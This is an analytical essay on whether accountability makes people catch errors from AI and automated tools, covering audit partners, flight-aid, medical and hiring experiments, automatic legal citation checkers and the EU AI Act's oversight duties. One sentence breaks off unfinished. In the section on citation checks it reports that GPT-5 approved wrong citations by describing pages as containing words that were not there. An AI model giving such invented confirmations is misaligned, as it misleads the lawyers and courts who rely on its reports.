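The PCAOB's case for Form AP also depended on people looking up the names. *Stakeholder Engagement with PCAOB Website Data* (Inget, Krupa and White, 2025), a paper by PCAOB staff and an academic, reports about 176,000 page views from searches of the database in 2017 and 400,000 in 2020. The count fell to about 264,000 in 2022, but by then the records omitted some types of search.

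Those figures are substantial, but they include automated programs and probably the PCAOB's own staff, and they don't show whether anyone changed a decision. Inget and colleagues note that existing research has found no significant investor response to the filings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) also describes early studies that found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. If investors ignore the names, a partner has little reason to worry about what they will think of her record.

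The PCAOB does not seem to have reviewed whether the rule improved audits. Its *Post-Implementation Review* lists four reviews of the effects of its requirements, and none is about naming partners. Its inspectors do check Form AP, on which firms name the partner. PCAOB (2025) reported that the form accounts for a large number of the deficiencies they find, which suggests that some firms struggle to complete it correctly.

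### Why the studies disagree

Harris would probably have blamed the use of a separate form. A British partner signs the opinion that investors will read, while an American partner's name appears in a database weeks later. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large investors, also doubted that a separate form would create the same sense of accountability as a signature. But Dutch partners signed their reports too, and audits did not visibly improve, so the difference between signing and listing cannot be the whole explanation.

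American partners may also have had less room to improve. The PCAOB could already penalise them personally, investors could threaten them with lawsuits, and the company's managers and directors knew who they were. Directors of large companies often interview several candidates before choosing a partner. A retired Deloitte partner told the PCAOB that shareholders at annual meetings "not only had my name but could see my face". Britain does not allow American-style class actions, in which many investors sue together, so its partners may have had less to fear before the reform.

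Weak measures of audit quality add to the uncertainty. Managers prepare the accounts, so a change in accruals may reflect their decisions or the state of the economy rather than the auditor's work. If a partner checks twice as much and finds nothing wrong, the accounts look the same as if she had checked nothing. Counting accounts that companies later correct would be a better measure, but an average of more than two years passes between the start of a misstated period and the announcement of the correction, so Cunningham and colleagues could not use corrections in a study of the first year.

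They also could not use PCAOB inspection results, which would come closer to measuring the audit itself. Firms may now find those results easier to dispute, though. One law firm, quoted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says "there has never been a better time" to challenge the findings.

I find the American result more convincing than the British one as evidence about naming, because

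## Experiments on whether accountable reviewers catch machine errors

The studies of named audit partners had to use company accounts to infer how well people checked. In a laboratory, researchers can plant errors and count how many each reviewer catches. They can also test separately whether reviewers look at the evidence, whether they recognise an error when they do, and whether fear of blame changes either. Most recent trials with doctors cover only the first two questions, because they did not vary what the doctors would have to answer for.

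### Students and a fallible flight aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias in 2000. Students used a computer to do a simplified version of a commercial pilot's work. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button each time their plane passed a marker on a map. An automated aid alerted them when they needed to respond and gave instructions.

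The aid sometimes failed to report an event, and if the student missed it too, the researchers counted an error of omission. At other times the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who obeyed made an error of commission. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, so they could catch every mistake by checking another part of the same screen.

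The researchers told one group that they were not accountable. Each of the other groups expected to have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they kept the symbol on target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy, which covered the work that the aid could get wrong, made fewer errors of both kinds. Those accountable for speed or for keeping the symbol on target did not.

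*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives error rates from a companion experiment on the same kind of task that did not vary accountability. Eighty students each faced 100 events, and half the students had the aid. The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

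Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the rest. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed its instructions despite underestimating its accuracy, which suggests that general doubts about a tool do not make people check a particular output.

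Skitka's group also found that two-person crews missed as many events, and followed as many wrong instructions, as students working alone. That fits *Lexos*, where none of the five signatories checked the citations. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing an event when no instruction appeared).

### Pilots did not respond in the same way

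Professionals were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with planted automation failures. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found it afterwards by comparing pilots who already differed. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. The study may have found the first result because it was too small to detect a modest effect. Pilots also already answer for their passengers' lives, so a researcher's questions may add little. Students in psychology experiments normally answer for nothing, so the same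 questions may change their behaviour a good deal. Lawyers and doctors, who also answer for their work, resemble the pilots more than the students.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat task, where the most serious error is mistaking a friend for an enemy. They used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The result is consistent with Skitka's, which also came from students.

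### When accountability improves thinking

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) breaks accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Changing any of these can change the effect of accountability. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that people think hardest, and most critically about their own views, when they learn before forming an opinion that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people reached a judgment than with how things turned out, and entitled to ask about the judgment.

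People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to drift towards that view, which takes less effort than thinking the matter through. People who commit themselves before learning that they will be held accountable tend to defend what they have already done, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. The two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* stood by invented opinions after the court had questioned them. A court can order a lawyer to explain a filing only after he has submitted it. The order can lead to punishment for a lawyer who did not check, but it may make him less willing to admit the error.

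Accountability is also unhelpful when reviewers know what their immediate audience wants, as Cigna's medical directors did. One of the directors, Debby Day, answered to managers who scored her on productivity, much like the speed condition in Skitka's experiment. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish her for overriding an AI alert also knows which answer is safer.

Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability can correct mistakes caused by too little effort or attention, but not mistakes that people lack the training to see. In expert work, a frightened reviewer may therefore look longer at a flawed diagnosis and still not know that it is flawed.

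### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Many American health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor edits and sends. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in 2025, in a simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty practising primary-care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. Of the two more dangerous drafts, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

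At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error. Only five noticed the problem with the diabetic child, and only one corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, a fifth or more must have edited the draft and left the error in. Recognising ketoacidosis is well within a primary-care doctor's training, so these doctors probably read the draft as writing to improve and did not go back to the patient's message to ask what was wrong with the child. David Cooper did something similar when he read the *Lexos* briefs in full and caught none of the false citations.

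The simulation shows that a qualified reviewer can let most planted errors through. It did not compare these doctors with others who wrote their replies from scratch, so it does not show how many of the four problems they would have missed without AI. It also did not vary accountability, so it does not show whether the threat of being held accountable would have helped.

### Faulty advice for doctors trained in AI

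Qazi and colleagues did include a comparison group in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

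| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the harm because they include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the gap in those cases was about twice as large, roughly 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. On that assumption, the doctors still got more than half of the cases with faulty advice right, which suggests that many of them resisted it.

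The doctors made these errors even though they were free to ignore the recommendations and had completed twenty hours of training. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also did not vary how accountable the doctors were.

Experience gives some protection against machine errors. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists had the skill to rate most of the images correctly, but they misrated more than half after a wrong suggestion.

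### Looking and recognising

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a reviewer can come to accept a machine's error. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the system without consulting readily available evidence. In strong automation bias, she follows it despite knowing of evidence that contradicts it. The paper associates the weak form with negligence, and courts have likewise treated it as negligence when lawyers never opened the cases they cited.

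Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that their student participants made errors of omission because their attention lapsed. They made errors of commission partly because they didn't take the other instruments into account and partly because they believed the aid had better judgment. More checking helps when people overlook the other instruments, but it may do little when they trust the aid's judgment over their own.

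For some questions, reviewers have no readily available evidence to check an answer against. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Showing people the model's two best answers made them much more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they gained no meaningful accuracy and adopted the wrong answer more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. Reviewers' judgment may therefore be most useful before they see the machine's answer.

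Gaube and colleagues distinguish how detectable an error is from how capable the reviewer is. A nonexistent case is easy to detect because almost any lawyer can search for its name, and the search will usually expose it. A lawyer who misses one probably did not look. A radiologist who misses a tumour, however, may have looked carefully and still not seen it, and a heavier penalty would not make her better at seeing tumours.

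Comparable trials with lawyers as the reviewers are hard to find. In the nearest test from law, *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 looked for errors planted in briefs. It caught 84.4% of them overall, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that around six in ten of its warnings were wrong. An AI checker has no licence to lose, but it searches every time, so its remaining mistakes are mostly failures to recognise an error or find the source. A lawyer who relied on it would have to sort the real warnings from the false ones herself.

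### Reminders, duties and money

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them check a machine's output. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 93 people chose between job applicants. A dashboard gave each applicant a suitability score, which participants could verify by opening more detailed screens. Participants checked more thoroughly when they were warned that the system made errors, but not when they were told that they were responsible for the decision.

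The experiment had so few people spread over several groups that it could easily have missed a modest effect. But the reminder may also have had no effect because participants, though told they were responsible, had little reason to expect that anyone would ask them to explain themselves. The students who improved in Skitka's experiment expected to justify their work. A sentence above a signature line, like the one Florida added for every filing, is closer to the reminder than to what Skitka's students expected, unless judges regularly ask signers what they checked.

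A specific duty to monitor the AI seems to work better. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service employees. People with little accountability for monitoring AI output became more complacent and more often confirmed false information. A heavy workload or a complex task made this worse. Holding people accountable for the outcome weakened the link between complacency and the tendency to act on the AI's errors. Lerner and Tetlock's preference for judging the process may therefore not hold in every setting. Some of the measures recorded what people were willing or inclined to do, which is weaker evidence than a count of errors caught.

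Money is another way to raise the stakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave had people solve reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers. In one experiment with 450 people, some received a bonus for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they were right. This raised the share of the AI's wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

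That is a large improvement, but people with a bonus at stake still accepted most of the bad advice. The experiment combined the bonus with feedback, so it does not show the effect of the bonus alone. Feedback may have mattered more, because it exposed the assistant's mistakes within seconds. Arleesha Wilson, the suspended Ohio lawyer, learned of her false citations from the other side about two weeks after filing, and a doctor who sends a patient a wrong reply may never learn of the mistake.

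### "Don't blame me": responsibility without a choice

While the experiments discussed so far tested whether responsibility changes how people review, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the design of the review changes how responsible people feel.

In one experiment, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

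Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. But participants with two actions felt as responsible as those with six, so limiting the options reduced the sense of responsibility only when it left no real choice.

People given only one action also made the best decisions, because the AI had already chosen for them. Having two or four options instead of six did not improve accuracy, so in this experiment the AI's help raised performance only when it left people with nothing useful to decide. All groups could reject every action, but they hardly ever did, perhaps because doing nothing could not save the drone.

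The responsibility that people shed did not clearly shift to the AI or its developer. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. Ratings of the AI are less clear because the paper's summary reports no change, but its detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

Faas and colleagues measured how people judged themselves. Outsiders may judge them more harshly, as mock jurors did with radiologists who had read a scan only once. A reviewer who can do little except click "approve" may not feel that she made the decision, even though the law treats it as hers. If the pilots who felt accountable checked more because of that feeling, restricting reviewers in this way would also weaken their motive to check, but the drone study did not test this.

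### Which experiments tested accountability

The table separates experiments that changed what people had to answer for from those that only counted errors or changed something else.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What the researchers varied | Did accountability help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Students | What they answered for | Yes, for accuracy or overall performance |
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | Accountability | No significant effect |
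| Combat task | Students | Accountability and the aid's reliability | Yes, with the less reliable aid |
| Hiring dashboard | 93 participants | Reminders of errors or responsibility | No effect from the responsibility reminder |
| Le and Kunz | Mixed, including service employees | Accountability for monitoring | Yes |
| Shaw and Nave | 450 participants | Bonus with feedback | Not tested; fewer accepted bad advice |
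| Biro and colleagues | Primary-care doctors | Nothing | Not tested |
| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors trained in AI | Errors in the advice | Not tested |
| Faas and colleagues | 274 participants | Number of available actions | Not tested; people with no choice felt less responsible |

Accountability showed the clearest benefits among students and service workers, while the one experiment here that made licensed professionals accountable found no significant effect. The doctors' trials tested the relevant kind of reviewer but did not vary accountability. No study in the table gave practising lawyers, doctors or auditors realistic AI output and told a random half that they would have to explain their checks, which would settle the matter.

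### How a laboratory differs from an office

The machines in these experiments make errors unusually often. The flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events, four of the 18 drafted patient messages contained errors, and the altered advice in Qazi's trial was wrong in half the cases. Frequent errors should make reviewers more suspicious, but Biro and colleagues suggest that even their doctors may have relaxed because most drafts were sound. If a tool errs once in 200 drafts and a doctor reviews 20 a day, she will see one bad draft every two weeks, and she may catch a smaller share of bad drafts than the doctors in the simulation did.

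The sessions were also short, at 75 minutes for Qazi's doctors and little more than an hour for the flight students, so the experiments show little about how attentive a reviewer is after six months with the same tool. On the other hand, participants had no time to learn a tool's typical mistakes, which an experienced user might recognise.

No participant could lose a licence or harm a patient, which probably made some of them less careful than they would be at work. But accountability is more certain in the laboratory, where a student knows that an interview will follow the session. In practice, Cigna expected few patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and a lawyer may file unchecked citations for years before an opponent looks one up. A severe penalty that is rarely imposed may affect people less than a mild one that always is, but these experiments do not compare the two.

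Some newer studies use more realistic tasks. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, designed a randomised test in which doctors interview virtual patients with help from a voice-based AI assistant. The test measures diagnostic accuracy and overreliance, but does not test accountability.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment under way in India, asks people to forecast demand for a product. It separately varies their trust in an AI tool and who is accountable for the tool's errors. The trial is due to run until December 2027.

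## Designing a review step that can catch errors

Penalties for unchecked work come after the error, but an organisation can act earlier by deciding what its reviewers see, how long they have and what they may refuse. In *Lexos*, David Cooper did not know that a colleague had used ChatGPT, and Michael Doell was too junior to question the main drafter. Cigna's medical directors spent only seconds on each denial. A heavier penalty would not have given these reviewers the information, authority or time they lacked.

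### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include time, resources and clear responsibilities, as well as understanding and control. Professionals who review AI outputs need five main things, and an outsider can look for signs that any of them is missing.

| What the reviewer needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | A refusal needs a manager's consent, but an approval does not |
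| Access to an independent source | The review screen shows only the AI output, and the reviewer opens nothing else |
| Competence | The reviewer opens the right source and still passes errors that another expert spots |
| Time | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the material |
| A reason to expect errors | Nobody can tell the reviewer how often the tool is wrong |

Reviewers can have formal authority to override software but find it hard to use. Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that some American agencies make staff justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Such a rule discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. Under a fairer rule, staff would give a short reason whether they agreed with the software or overrode it.

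More of one condition rarely makes up for the lack of another. An extra hour does not help a reviewer who cannot see the patient's record or lacks the training to interpret it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that authors commonly call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

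### Two hours of checking against a fine

Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour would need two hours to look up the citations in an AI-drafted brief, so checking costs $600. Suppose also that an unchecked brief has a 50% chance of containing a false citation, that someone notices a false citation 10% of the time, and that the fine is $5,000. Skipping the check then costs her $250 on average (0.5 × 0.1 × $5,000), so she won't check if she cares only about money.

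| Change | Chance that someone notices | Fine | Expected fine | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $5,000 | $250 | $600 |
| Triple the fine | 10% | $15,000 | $750 | $600 |
| Triple detection | 30% | $5,000 | $750 | $600 |
| Cut checking to half an hour | 10% | $5,000 | $250 | $150 |

Tripling the fine and tripling detection give this lawyer the same reason to check, but better detection also catches more of the faulty briefs that other lawyers still file. At 10% detection, 90 out of every 100 of those briefs go unnoticed, however large the fine. At 30%, opponents or judges find 20 more of them. A large fine also works only on people who can pay it. Arleesha Wilson, the suspended Ohio lawyer, had paid none of her $7,500 sanction by the time of her disciplinary hearing. Fines are attractive because a court can raise them without extra work, while better detection requires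 someone to look up citations.

The last row is the most promising because checking saves the lawyer money if it takes half an hour, even when fines and detection stay the same.

The calculation also assumes that she knows the risk. If she believes her brief has only a 1% chance of containing a false citation, she expects to lose $5 by not checking. The fine would have to reach $600,000 before two hours of checking looked worthwhile to her, and certain detection would raise the expected fine only to $50. An honest warning about the tool's error rate would do more to make her check than a larger fine or certain detection.

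Real lawyers risk more than a fine. If reputational damage and a lost client brought the total loss to $20,000, the expected loss in the first row would be $1,000, so checking would pay even there. Many lawyers who skip the check are therefore probably underestimating the risk or not considering it. *Who Checks the Citations?* lists cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time.

### A better model and a less attentive reviewer

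The second calculation also uses assumed figures. A reviewer sees 1,000 outputs. At first, 2% are wrong and she catches 60% of the errors. Then the model improves until only 0.2% are wrong. She now sees one error in every 500 outputs on average, so her attention drifts and she catches only 20% of the errors.

| Situation | Errors | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
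| Original model | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Better model, same attention | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Better model, less attention | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Model gets worse again, less attention | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |

The better model is still an improvement, because even if the reviewer stopped reviewing, two errors would get through instead of eight. But her review now achieves very little. At three minutes per output, the batch takes her 50 hours, which is about four hours for each error caught with the original model and 125 hours with the better one.

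The last row shows the risk if an update or a new kind of case brings the error rate back to 2% without anyone telling the reviewer. Twice as many errors then get through as at the start, even though the same person is signing the same form. Growth in volume has a similar effect. If the organisation responds to the better model by producing 10,000 outputs and the reviewer still catches 20% of the errors, 16 get through.

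An organisation with a very accurate tool should therefore not divide its reviewer's time evenly across outputs. It could have the reviewer closely check those most likely to be wrong or cause harm, if it can identify them, and use other methods to monitor the error rate of the rest.

### A link for every citation

The National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes that courts require every legal authority in an electronic filing to have a working hyperlink to an official source or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to link an invented case would discover before filing that it does not exist, and a judge could open each authority with a click. One of the judges who withdrew AI-assisted orders took a similar precaution by having his staff print every cited case.

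The proposal has a precedent. In 2020 New York's Commercial Division allowed its judges to require lawyers to link to the authorities they cite. Linking adds little work for a lawyer who is already opening each case, as she should be.

However, the rule's model text exempts people without lawyers unless a judge orders otherwise. The exemption is understandable because many of them cannot afford Westlaw, but it leaves out most of the recorded American cases. Lawyers can also avoid linking by certifying in good faith that it would be an undue burden because of their office technology.

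A working link proves only that a page exists. The link may lead to a different case from the one named, or to the right case with a holding that contradicts the brief. The National Law Review concedes that lawyers could still mischaracterise real authorities. If software inserts the links, the lawyer may not open any of them.

Free access to case law would make linking and checking easier. *Who Checks the Citations?* contrasts the United States with Canada, where the nonprofit database CanLII offers free judgments from every jurisdiction. One Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search on CanLII".

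### What automatic citation checks catch

Software can do some of the looking up. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a paper by Princeton researchers, tested whether AI agents could find errors planted in excerpts from briefs. The two best systems made different trade-offs.

| System | Share of errors caught | Share of warnings that were right | False alarms per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the researchers' own software | 84.4% | 40.8% | About 122 |
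| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% | About 20 |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5 would suit a lawyer who wants to miss as few errors as possible and is willing to check many false alarms. Opus would suit a court clerk with hundreds of filings to screen, who would soon start ignoring a tool whose warnings were usually wrong. In practice both would raise more false alarms for each real error, because the researchers put errors in half of the brief excerpts and errors are probably rarer in real briefs. Newer models may well do better.

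Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database CourtListener. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that a CourtListener lookup could not find, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged almost two-thirds. A court that relied on such a tool could accuse someone of inventing a real case, so a person with access to a full database should check every warning.

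The review also takes time. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though half the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It ran out of its allotted 30 steps in 29.5% of the tests. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents automatically at or before filing. In the first calculation, if screening raised the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, the lawyer's expected fine would rise from $250 to $1,500, with no change in the fine itself. Screening before filing would be kinder, since she could correct the brief and avoid punishment.

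The hardest errors to catch involve real cases. In the Princeton paper, GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, and the team's blog summary gives a much lower figure. The researchers blame missing page numbers in free databases. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave 14 versions of AI models the text of the cited page, and they still missed many wrong page numbers. They caught 93–100% of citations when Verma substituted an unrelated case, but when only the page number was changed, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

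In one of Verma's examples, a passage cited a case for the rule that courts must read statements in context, but he had changed the page number to one about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 marked the citation as correct and generated a supporting statement that does not appear on that page. In about two-thirds of the errors of this kind that it missed, GPT-5 described the page as expressly containing words that were not there. In such cases, a lawyer who reads the checker's explanation instead of the page would be relying on invented text to confirm a wrong citation.

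Telling the models to look for the quoted words on the page helped them catch more errors, but it also led them to flag more correct citations. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, caught 73% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 60%, and wrongly flagged 20% of correct citations, up from 13%. A wrong page number is often a harmless slip, so these figures probably overstate the danger to a court. They are still a reason not to treat a checker's approval as verification.

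A citation check does not cover some false statements, such as the invented testimony in Stephen Aarons's brief and the invented plaintiffs in the Mississippi order. CourtListener does not show whether a later court has overturned a decision, so a tool that depends on it can approve a case that is no longer good law. Checking a brief's citations also will not reveal an important case that the brief leaves out.

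### Logs, second readers and planted errors

A log of what the reviewer opened is easy to keep because the software can record it automatically. Like the time spent on a claim, the log can prove that a reviewer skipped a source, but it can't prove that she read one, since a reviewer who knows about the log can open every source without reading any. Close monitoring may also push her to focus on the record instead of the review. Logs also have to be kept, because a court may not rule on a faulty filing for months.

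A second person can recheck a random sample of approved outputs. Gaube and colleagues include this in a radiology example, where a senior radiologist audits colleagues' decisions. The second reader should not see the first reader's verdict, because she may defer to it. Sampling takes a lot of expert time and finds few errors directly. In the original situation above, eight errors remain after the first review, and a 10% sample would miss all eight about 43% of the time. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how well the process works over many batches.

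The organisation can measure the reviewer's performance more quickly by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many she catches. The planted errors also give her a reason to expect mistakes. If the organisation adds 20 of them to the better model's 1,000 outputs, the share of faulty outputs she sees rises from 0.2% back to about 2%, which may keep her attention closer to its old level.

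The result is only a rough estimate. If she catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that do harm, because a reviewer who finds every invented case name may still miss a misdescribed holding. Someone must write the errors, keep them secret, and remove every one she misses before it reaches a patient or a court. A hospital that cannot guarantee that missed errors will be removed should run the test on old cases.

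Planting errors also helps interpret a record with no refusals. If the reviewer catches most of the planted errors, the tool is probably good.

### Can a human reviewer make a flawed system look safe?

Green surveyed 41 policies and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that a person keeps discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. He found two flaws in them.

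People mostly cannot oversee algorithms in the way policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of how the algorithm works do not reliably help. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green points out that judging such a prediction can be harder than making one.

If oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should use. It also moves blame from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

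Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on the same assumption in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, a judge's ability to ignore it is not enough protection.

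He wants to keep people involved in these decisions. He also wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to win public approval. People should decide alone when an algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs human judgment. He would rely mostly on the algorithm when it is reliable and the decision needs little judgment, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

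Defenders of oversight concede much of this. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight can fail easily and may sometimes be impossible. They propose designing it better and no longer relying on one person at the last moment. In their framework, a radiologist corrects individual reports, developers watch for a decline in performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can demand that the developers retrain the model. This would help in the second calculation, since developers who track the error rate could notice it rising again when a tired reviewer would not.

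The reply answers Green's first objection better than his second. Better oversight can catch more mistakes, but as Green anticipated, it also makes it harder to argue against a system that would be unjust even if it were accurate. The framework is a proposal, and its supporters have yet to show that it reduces harm.

Green's first objection applies to some professions more than others. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists much more easily than find a good one, but a judge who reads a risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will commit another crime. Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard for citations, if someone makes sure it happens, but a much weaker one for predictions that nobody can verify at the time. Cigna's denials fit his second objection better, because the doctors' signatures made an automatic process look like medical judgment. His demand for evidence that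 the review works before anyone relies on it makes sense in all these fields.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between providers, who develop a high-risk AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must build in suitable measures, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The overseers must be able to:

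- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The Act describes automation bias as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, and it requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors in the Pakistan trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of AI training.

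A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification helps avoid the problem in *Lexos*, where each lawyer relied on somebody else to check. But EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if it is deemed disproportionate, even though a false match may do the most harm in those uses.

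The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who holds the job, but not whether that person has ever been able to refuse an output.

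Together, the two articles cover authority and competence well, and they give overseers some reason to expect errors. They are vaguer about the other two needs, time and an independent source to check against. "Support" could include enough time, but the text sets no minimum, and neither article expressly gives the overseer an independent source. The Act also covers less professional work than its language may suggest. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not a lawyer's own drafting tool.

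These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the original date of August 2, 2026.

The delay occurred mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only the one on quality management. Companies therefore still lack an agreed standard for effective oversight.

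Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it may never have to meet Article 14.
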